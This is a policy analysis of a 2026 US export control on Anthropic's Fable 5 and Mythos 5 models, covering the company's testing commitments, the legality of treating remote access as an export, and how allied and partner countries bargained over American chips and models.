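On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend software and networks. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards could therefore, in principle, give anyone abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders.

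The government learned that Amazon researchers had reported a weakness in those safeguards. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone but kept its older models online.

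| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 American institutions |
| 1 July | Anyone | American institutions, with most foreign partners still waiting |

The figure for 26 June comes from Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick called these institutions "trusted partners" and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that all of them were American.

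On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its international partners, but it wrote that day that it was still coordinating with the government on doing so.

### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick and Anthropic described the exchange differently. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote on 26 June that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but did not elaborate. DW, citing Reuters, reported that under the terms of his 30 June letter, Anthropic had agreed to find and fix security risks proactively, share information with the government and work with it on standards for future models.

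Anthropic's own list goes further. When a new model materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will give designated officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, so they can test both alongside its engineers before a broad release. The company will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse. It will also set up teams to work on the government's research priorities, supply computing power for official testing, and help write a shared, voluntary standard for evaluation and security that other leading developers could adopt.

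Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects harmful requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also makes Fable 5 turn away more harmless coding requests, which go to an older model instead.

It is unclear how much of this the export control caused. Anthropic had already let the US government test models before release for nearly two years, and it describes its commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. An executive order of 2 June had also asked developers to voluntarily offer the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The new classifier is the clearest effect of the export control, but Anthropic says the gap it closed was minor because weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws.

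Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the problem small, but the government's own case is thin. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an official risk evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

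### A safety standard for one company

Unlike anything in the Diffusion Rule, a promise to let officials test models before release is a safety standard, though a loose one. Anthropic has not said who decides which models qualify, and no test result would automatically stop a release. The tests cover national security, so officials might never examine how a model behaves when it works unsupervised.

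Lutnick wrote about "diversion risks", a term used for chip smuggling. But a model on an American server stays where it is, and anyone with an account can reach it. A filter that refuses dangerous requests is therefore a security measure as well as a safety measure, because it keeps hostile users from the model's dangerous capabilities. This probably helps explain why the government wanted model tests from Anthropic when it had never asked chip buyers for them. It also suggests that the government's interest in testing may not extend to dangers unrelated to hostile users.

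The commitments do not bind any other company, but other companies face the threat of a similar letter. Kessler told the committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path in the executive order. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), that order explicitly barred mandatory government licensing. Ten days after the order, the government imposed a licence requirement by letter.

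On 26 June, at the government's request, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. There was no public order against the model. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, and both companies were pressing for a codified review instead of case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop: Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

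The result that allies could most easily adopt may be a common scale for grading jailbreaks, which Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners have begun drafting. Anthropic proposes four measures: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the June weakness would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. An agreed scale would have given the government a threshold for acting and Anthropic a basis for objecting. But the drafters are American companies grading weaknesses in their own products, and an allied regulator that adopted the scale would also be adopting their judgement of what counts as severe.

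No allied government appears in either side's account of the terms. Foreign users still got the new classifier because Anthropic serves the same model to everyone. A condition imposed on one American supplier therefore reached its customers worldwide without any country adopting a rule, but it applies to them only as long as they stay with that supplier.

### Why the company gave way so fast

Anthropic had no other government to turn to, and without a deal it could not sell its flagship product. It also relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to list its shares. Fortune (2026) noted that open hostility with the administration could stand in the way of the listing, as could the risk that officials might switch off its models again. The US government has this kind of leverage over American suppliers, but a foreign buyer can weigh American technology against a rival's. We can therefore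 infer little from this case about how a foreign government would respond to a demand for tests.

Anthropic's relations with the government were also changing in those weeks. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and the two were in court. Then Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met President Trump at the G7 summit in France, and Trump later said that he no longer saw the company as a national security threat, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Officials may have lifted the controls because relations had improved, and cited the commitments as a convenient reason. This one case cannot show whether the commitments or the improved relations led to the decision. OpenAI showed restraint without a comparable feud, which is some evidence that the threat of controls mattered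 by itself, although the company might have agreed to a staged release under the executive order anyway.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence by private letter, in this case because an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. He wrote that officials feared this, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the fear had some factual basis, given the models' reported abilities, but finds no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their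 country or purpose.

Even if the government may control the model, it still has to show that answering a foreigner's question exports it. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that chatting with a model is not a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or code. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release if the technology stays hidden. Its older advice that remote use is not an export, last repeated in 2014, was still on its website in June.

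The government's best reply is distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a rival can reproduce the model's abilities from enough answers, access does leak the technology. The essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the regulations do not count showing a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, under which each answer could be controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. However, Lutnick's order named the models, not their answers.

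The order has a stronger legal basis where it covers Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving them that access probably counts as a release.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of American goods, software and technology when that use poses a serious risk, according to Baker McKenzie. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not have this power yet. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators also pass bills to settle doubts about existing powers.

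In a letter of 18 June, four House members from both parties also questioned the procedure, asking whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law prescribes for identifying emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same ability and what would get the controls lifted. Kessler later told the House committee that private letters like the department's do not necessarily go through the interagency process that a licence does.

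No court has ruled on these controls. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the controls ended (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). A company in Anthropic's position has little reason to sue, so the government can probably use the power again before a judge examines it. In November, BIS addressed remote access by licensing the chips that go into data centres, which is legally much safer. Allies who negotiate for access to models are therefore bargaining over a power that a court could take away.

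### What allied governments did

Downing Street spent several days lobbying the White House for a British exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment. American officials indicated that any relaxation would more likely apply to everyone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

The European Union also opened talks with Washington rather than with Anthropic. The company had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order took that access away within days.

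G7 leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other nations access to advanced American models. The partners could have been countries or companies. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reported that the leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The statement did not set up the scheme. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) adds that the summit did not address how American and Chinese technology is used in other members' jurisdictions.

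The United States had unusual leverage over close allies, who wanted two particular models badly enough to raise them with the president and could not get them elsewhere. According to public reporting, the government used that leverage on Anthropic but did not ask allies to test models or adopt a safety rule in return for access, and no ally offered to. Private talks may have gone further.

Some plans that commentators linked to the cut-off came before it. On 3 June, the European Commission published its Tech Sovereignty Package, which includes a new chips law and a system for grading how independent cloud services are. Four days after the order, a British minister told the House of Lords about £1.6 billion for British AI firms and hardware, but the government had already set up those funds. Although the order may have made such spending easier to defend, neither plan is evidence that it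 drove allies to spend more.

### What they said about it

Public comments were much harsher than the decisions. President Emmanuel Macron of France said nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington could shut it off at any moment, and Newsday reported that he had pressed Trump on access. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). In *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026), Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, condemned the order and called for faster investment in European computing. The French AI and Digital Council warned in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that access cut-offs were becoming normal. The Commission's spokesperson was milder and acknowledged that the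 new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns.

*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described companies rushing towards "sovereign" AI, meaning systems that a country or firm controls itself. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* more modestly advised clients to find every internal tool that called the two models, work out which foreign staff could reach them, and consider a substitute, such as an older Anthropic model.

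The immediate loss was limited because the models had been out for only three days, few businesses could have come to depend on them, and Fable 5 returned in under three weeks. In the acceptance model, r rose but L was still small. The loss from a future interruption would be larger if customers had spent a year building on one model, so buyers who foresee this have reason to keep their systems easy to move between suppliers.

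### Britain's testers lose access and get it back

Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both June models before their release. In the Lords debate (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), one member said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had launched anyway. He asked for a law that would let the institute delay or block a launch. The minister confirmed the testing but did not promise the law, so the institute's work still depended on the goodwill of American developers.

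On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for American organisations only, and for the first time it left the British institute out of its testing before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month Politico reported the reason: the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and called this its policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Nobody reported a new export control order, so after June a request was apparently enough.

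In October the administration reversed itself and again let American developers give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) credits the reversal to quiet lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

The American government had a reasonable motive for going first, because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before defenders have used it. A short delay would also do Britain little harm if its testers still saw the model before launch, but Mythos 5.1 reached customers without British testing. The American government's influence got CAISI more time with Anthropic's models but shut out an evaluator with long experience of testing them. Chatham House had warned in July that excluding allied safety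 institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

Britain regained its access by lobbying, without having to meet any published condition, so an institute in Japan or South Korea that wanted the same access would not know what to offer in return.

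## How partner countries have responded

Britain regained early access to American models by lobbying. Governments that want American chips have usually had to promise something in return. For example, five countries each accepted a security rule or took a political step that Washington wanted, but there is no public sign that any of them adopted safety testing in exchange for access.

| Country | American offer | American request | Response | Safety testing gained |
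|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Nvidia chips and a Microsoft investment; since July 2026, chips without a licence for approved companies | Removal of Chinese equipment; security and reporting | The AI company G42 cut its Chinese ties | None known |
| Saudi Arabia | Nvidia chips for the AI company Humain | Security and reporting | Humain accepted | None known |
| Malaysia | Continued supply of chips | Monitoring of chip shipments | New permits for re-exporting chips | None known |
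| India | A place in Pax Silica and a promise of wider access | Cooperation on trusted supply chains | Joined, while trying to depend less on American chips | None known |
| Kazakhstan | A place in Pax Silica; chips under licence | The same cooperation, and perhaps a choice between blocs | Joined both the American and the Chinese initiative | None known |

Five cases are too few to establish a general rule. They are well known because the bargaining was public or contested, so they would not include a government that quietly accepted testing terms. The parties have published few of their terms, so "none known" means only that nobody has announced any. The cases also cannot show what each country would have done without American pressure, although several had made similar choices before it began.

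### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates' bargain is the most explicit of the five. The Carnegie Endowment described G42's break with Chinese companies, which led to a formal deal in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* credits the deal with inspiring the Diffusion Rule. By that account, one company's concessions helped shape the conditions that BIS later set for buyers in most of the world.

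An "intergovernmental assurance agreement" involving Washington and Abu Dhabi backed the investment. Microsoft and G42 announced that the agreement committed them to best practices for the secure, trusted and responsible development of AI. This commitment comes closest to a safety condition of all the terms in the five cases. But the full agreement is not public, and the announcement did not mention evaluations, dangerous capabilities or an inspector. A company could meet a promise of "responsible AI" with an ethics policy and some staff training.

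G42 adopted a safety practice soon afterwards. In May 2024 it joined fifteen other companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge made at the Seoul AI summit, and in February 2025 it published a framework for testing its models for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft also signed the pledge and may have encouraged G42, its new partner, to do so. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed too, and the United States put it on the Entity List eight months after the summit. Since the pledge attracted a company that had no prospect of an American reward, G42's signature is weak evidence that access to chips leads companies to test their models.

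Chips reached the Gulf slowly. Licensing rules older than the Diffusion Rule still applied there after the Trump administration abandoned that rule. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security 2026) estimates that this is enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year. The department attached security and reporting requirements, and reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the Emirates to fulfil investment pledges. By July 2026 G42 had received only a first batch.

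BIS then removed most of the conditions. A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5, which holds America's long-standing allies. The Emirati government and approved companies no longer need licences for advanced chips, but other Emirati buyers still do. No other state in the Middle East has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). BIS lists the approved companies in a supplement to its regulations, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026). It could presumably remove a company that misbehaved.

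BIS justified the change partly by the Emirates' commitments to protect sensitive American technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Just Security, however, found no new security commitments or visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. Both accounts could be right if BIS was relying on earlier commitments. But the old licences had also limited Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres, so BIS rewarded those commitments by giving up one way of enforcing them. Its November rule on remote access has since limited large contracts with Chinese customers but did not restore the other conditions.

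Diplomacy probably mattered more than compliance in the decision to end the conditions on G42's purchase. The Emirates had supported the United States in its war with Iran, and Iranian drones and missiles had struck Emirati data centres. Just Security also notes that the Emirati national security adviser had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. There is no public proof that this investment influenced the decision. The conditions lasted less than eight months, and the supplier ended them although no rival had made a better offer. The theory of fragmentation focuses on buyers who leave, but conditions are just as unlikely to last when the supplier loses interest in them.

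G42's break with China was also more the company's decision than the country's. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud remained in the Emirates, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, has put more money into a Paris data centre built around the French developer Mistral. Just Security interprets this as an interest in keeping options outside both the American and Chinese ecosystems.

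### Saudi Arabia

Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, got approval in the same announcement as G42 and under the same published conditions. It had announced purchases of 600,000 chips over three years, and it received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025.

The Commerce Department did not publish any commitment by Humain about Chinese suppliers. A remark from May 2024, before Humain existed, suggests that one would have been easy to get. Amit Midha, then head of Alat, a technology manufacturer owned by the same fund, told Bloomberg that his company would divest from China if the United States asked. He offered this political alignment before anyone had formally demanded it. No Saudi executive seems to have made a comparable offer about testing models, and the published American terms did not call for one.

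Saudi Arabia did not get the Emirates' new status in July 2026, so Humain still has to apply for licences. Just Security predicts that Saudi Arabia and Israel will ask for equal treatment, much as the Emirates' nuclear agreement lets them seek any better terms a neighbour receives. If they succeed, BIS will issue fewer licences, and a licence is the easiest place to attach a testing condition.

The Gulf may also need the best chips less than it did before. Most of its new AI deals apply existing technology, according to Just Security: Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, is working with IBM on industrial uses, and G42 is building banking tools with the Spanish bank Santander. The war has made data centres harder to build. Just Security estimates that a data centre in the Emirates would probably earn less than one in the United States, assuming a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction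 costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5 per cent of the investment each year. A buyer who cannot make full use of the chips will accept fewer conditions to get them, and one who only applies other companies' models has little to test before release.

### Malaysia and its neighbours

Malaysia has had to bargain while under suspicion as a smuggling route. In early 2025 a source told Reuters that organised smugglers were moving AI chips to China from Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, among other countries. That March, Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the *Financial Times* that Washington wanted his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips.

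Malaysia largely met the request. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI project that would run on Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the announcement a day later. In July the government began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export or re-route advanced American AI chips. This security rule is part of domestic law and resembles the re-export controls that CoCom asked non-members to adopt.

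Malaysia's permit system did not protect it from the licence requirement of November 2026. BIS may have had good reason to impose the requirement, since a permit system mainly catches exporters who apply for permits and does nothing about Chinese companies that rent chips inside Malaysia. Still, the contrast with the Emirates must be hard to explain in Kuala Lumpur. Reuters' source had named both countries as smuggling routes, yet within five months in 2026 BIS exempted approved Emirati companies from licence requirements and imposed them on Malaysian buyers.

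BIS imposed the same licence requirement on Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, and on Indonesia, a founding member of China's rival organisation, so political loyalty did not decide who needed a licence either. Bean notes that the American cargo-tracking project that begins in Panama is due to extend to Indonesia in its second phase, although Indonesia has not joined Pax Silica. A government in the region that wanted easier access would struggle to tell whether to tighten its customs checks, sign a declaration or do something else. The new licence requirement is less than three weeks old, so Malaysia's longer-term response is still unknown.

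Chinese suppliers would be the obvious alternative. The Hudson Institute (2026) argues that developing countries in Southeast Asia find Chinese offers difficult to resist because the benefits are immediate, even where American technology is more advanced. Google, which sells competing American technology, sponsored that research. Malaysia's government, however, withdrew its announcement of a Huawei project and gave the project up, probably under American pressure. Either way, the bargaining was about where chips come from and where they go, and Malaysia's new permits give its officials no information about the models that run on those chips.

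### India

India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, on the last day of an AI summit it was hosting. A year earlier, the Diffusion Rule had placed India in the middle tier, which was subject to quotas. Bhandari, a fellow at Carnegie India, saw the change as a reversal by Washington. In *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026), he notes that the access offered in the declaration had so far come with no licensing requirement. India and the United States also signed an AI Opportunity Partnership that month, according to ORF America's *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation*.

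India signed two American texts in February but kept hedging. In March, Bhandari wrote that he expected it to continue guarding against a crippling dependence on the United States, and he recommended that Washington promise not to withdraw technology arbitrarily once a partner has adopted it. In June, the order to Anthropic cut off all foreign users, including Indians.

Indian defence technology firms are already building specialised models that can run on older processors or Indian-made chips, so that they do not have to wait for American approvals, according to a Just Security article on technology cooperation between India and the United States. BIS lost a fifth of its staff in a year, and semiconductor trade associations complained that approvals were taking months instead of weeks. In the acceptance model, delay and unpredictability make American supply less valuable even if officials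 never refuse a sale.

The article does not include the firms' names or number, and India's government already wanted a domestic AI industry for other reasons. India's main computing capacity still comes from Nvidia and Google chips. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that unpredictable licensing gave some Indian firms one more reason to do what their government already favoured.

India is hedging by turning to its own products. According to Just Security, it has no desire to use Chinese models or hardware, but Bhandari thinks Indian firms may choose cheap Chinese AI hardware over Indian equipment. If the government did bar Chinese suppliers from AI, he expects it would do so for its own reasons rather than at Washington's request, as he thinks it did with Huawei in its telephone networks. He also thinks American controls have helped keep Chinese AI hardware out of India, because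 Chinese manufacturers short of chips have had to serve their home market first. If so, the controls have made Chinese hardware harder for India to get, but they have also made relying on the United States riskier, so they could have either increased or reduced American leverage over India.

India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, about two weeks after the Diffusion Rule and a year before it joined Pax Silica, so the access it later gained cannot explain that decision.

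### China's rival organisation

President Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026, a year after China proposed it. Representatives of 29 countries, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement on 16 July, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan were also founders.

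Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, and the foreign ministry's spokesman then counted 38 founding members (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Pax Silica, the American group, had 25 signatories in August, but they have much more economic weight because they include Japan, South Korea, Britain and the European Union.

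WAICO has a formal structure, which Pax Silica lacks. According to the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), the agreement creates a Council and a Secretariat. The Council needs two-thirds of its members present and decides by consensus, but if every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can pass a decision. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and as few as 18 could carry a vote. A small country therefore gets a say that it does not have over American licensing rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, added some legitimacy by speaking at the launch, where he argued that every nation needs a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

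The founding agreement gives safety a more prominent place than the *Pax Silica Declaration* does. Its stated aim is to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists safe, ethical and trustworthy AI among the objectives. But the main functions it lists are harmonising technical standards, making products work together and supporting open-source software. The first two concern compatibility, the commercial meaning of "standards", and none is model testing.

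Members do not appear to have promised much. Kazakhstan's official summary of the agreement covers civilian cooperation, narrowing technological gaps, and common approaches to governance, standards and safety. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) found no commitments in it on sharing data, access to computing, procurement or controlled technology. According to Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*, the Kazakh ministry that prepared the agreement expected joining to have no negative social, economic or legal consequences. So neither bloc asks its members to test anything. WAICO at least has a council that could adopt a testing standard by vote, though it is unclear whether outvoted members would have to follow it.

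### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the *Pax Silica Declaration* in Washington on 25 June 2026, along with the statement on AI opportunity. Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO.

The order of the signatures is misleading, because President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev backed China's proposal for an AI organisation before Pax Silica existed. He did so after a regional summit in Tianjin in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan supports China’s global AI cooperation plan*. American conditions did not cause Kazakhstan to turn to China. The Belfer Center (2026) traces Kazakhstan's practice of balancing Russia, China and the West to the first years of independence. It describes the country as leaning towards China to guard against Russia, and towards the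 United States, Europe and others to guard against both. With Russia and China as neighbours, Kazakhstan would probably hedge whatever the American chip rules were.

Kazakhstan nevertheless depends on American technology, which gives Washington a good deal of bargaining power. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia H200 chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan was waiting for an American export licence, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. In June 2026 the government signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data centre developer, for a site at Ekibastuz that the minister says will house 100,000 advanced processors at a planned cost of $10 billion. The country's two leading Kazakh-language models are built on open weights from the American company Meta.

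Washington has not used it to ask for safety measures. Kazakhstan's own AI law came into force on 18 January 2026, five months before the country joined Pax Silica and six before it joined WAICO, so the law can't be attributed to either bloc.

### The draft letter of August 2026

On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling partner countries that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones (Reuters text in The Jerusalem Post, *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*). The draft was addressed to all 35 signatories of the statement on AI opportunity, including some that had not joined Pax Silica, and did not mention China by name.

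*The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a US official who defended making allies choose by questioning how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative that China had designed to advance a competing vision. The worry has some substance, because a Pax Silica member might learn how partners protect sensitive technology and then sit on a committee in Shanghai that sets technical standards. But the US was asking a lot of its partners on the basis of very little, since Pax Silica is not binding and signatories of the statement on AI opportunity had agreed only to a "common purpose" and a "shared vision".

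The State Department does not seem to have sent the letter. The draft was undated, Reuters could not establish when it would be sent, and the department refused to comment on it. No later report that it was sent has surfaced, although governments do not always publicise such letters. The only responses to assess are therefore reactions to the leaked draft.

Those reactions were unfavourable. Kazakh officials did not comment publicly, but on 18 August the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI research platform together, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). The agreement is weak evidence of a reaction, since academies do not negotiate such agreements in four days. Uzbekistan, which belongs to WAICO but not to Pax Silica, responded more directly. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, told a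 technology forum that his country wanted both the advanced American chips and models and the much cheaper Chinese open-source models. Kazakhstan still belonged to both WAICO and Pax Silica on 22 October, when RUSI published its account.

The threat in the draft was also weak. A country that refused would lose its place in Pax Silica and the investment opportunities reserved for members, but Bean found that the initiative had produced few tangible results by the summer. Leaving WAICO could offend a powerful neighbour. Kazakhstan has some leverage of its own. It mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American reactor operators, according to The Times of Central Asia.

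Refusing licences for the Ekibastuz processors would be a much more serious threat, and Washington could carry it out under existing rules. But if the United States used that threat to get Kazakhstan out of WAICO, it would use up much of what Kazakhstan is willing to concede for American technology. It would then have little leverage left to ask the operators of the new data centre to test the models they train there.

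## Chinese chips and models as alternatives, and how safe they are

A country that turns down an American condition needs an alternative, which in AI is usually Chinese. Chinese chips are slow, and China makes too few to supply many foreign buyers. Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, but they cost much less to run and anyone can download them. A government can therefore replace an American model far more easily than an American chip.

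### Huawei's output

Huawei does not publish production figures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips in 2026, based on the supply of memory, which limits production. China makes little of the fastest type, high-bandwidth memory. The estimate included 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory, 430,000 with foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled by 2025, 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 80,000 with newly smuggled memory. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expects to ship a similar number.

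| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Peak speed per chip | 2 petaflops (Ascend 950) | 13.5 petaflops (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | Up to 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
| Approximate price per chip | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |
| Total output in 2026, counted in H100 chips | 880,000 | 23 million |

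A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, measured here at a low precision that suits running AI models. On these estimates, Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia this year, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range. Huawei's chips probably perform worse in practice than these figures suggest, because its programming software is years behind Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

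The chip count is uncertain. Tom's Hardware reports a much lower estimate for 2025 of 200,000 to 300,000 chips, which the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) took from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The estimates may differ partly because they treat chips with foreign parts differently, since a teardown of Huawei's best 2025 chip found processors from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. Both sources still put Huawei at only a few per cent of Nvidia's computing power. CFR, which wants to keep the export controls, expects the best American chips to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times by 2027. Neither chip count includes smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba.

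Buyers who only want to run finished models have a better alternative than these numbers suggest. A model's running speed often depends on how fast the chip can read its memory, and the best Ascend 950 and the B300 both cost about $5,000 per terabyte per second of memory speed. But Huawei will probably make only about 320,000 of that Ascend version this year, and the comparison relies on Epoch AI's guess at the Ascend's price.

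### How many chips China can sell abroad

Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), but it does not publish how many AI chips it sells abroad. Chinese customers want most of the chips it can make. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) expected the two companies to dominate sales of AI servers in China. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, said this autumn that its chips already outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), although the company concedes that Nvidia's Chinese sales are hard to measure. Because Washington restricts Nvidia's sales in China and Beijing promotes local suppliers, Huawei's success there is weak evidence that foreign buyers who were free to choose would pick its chips.

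Washington approved 35,000 Blackwell chips for the Emirati company G42. If they were all B300s, G42 would need about 236,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s to match their peak speed, more than a fifth of the 950s Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

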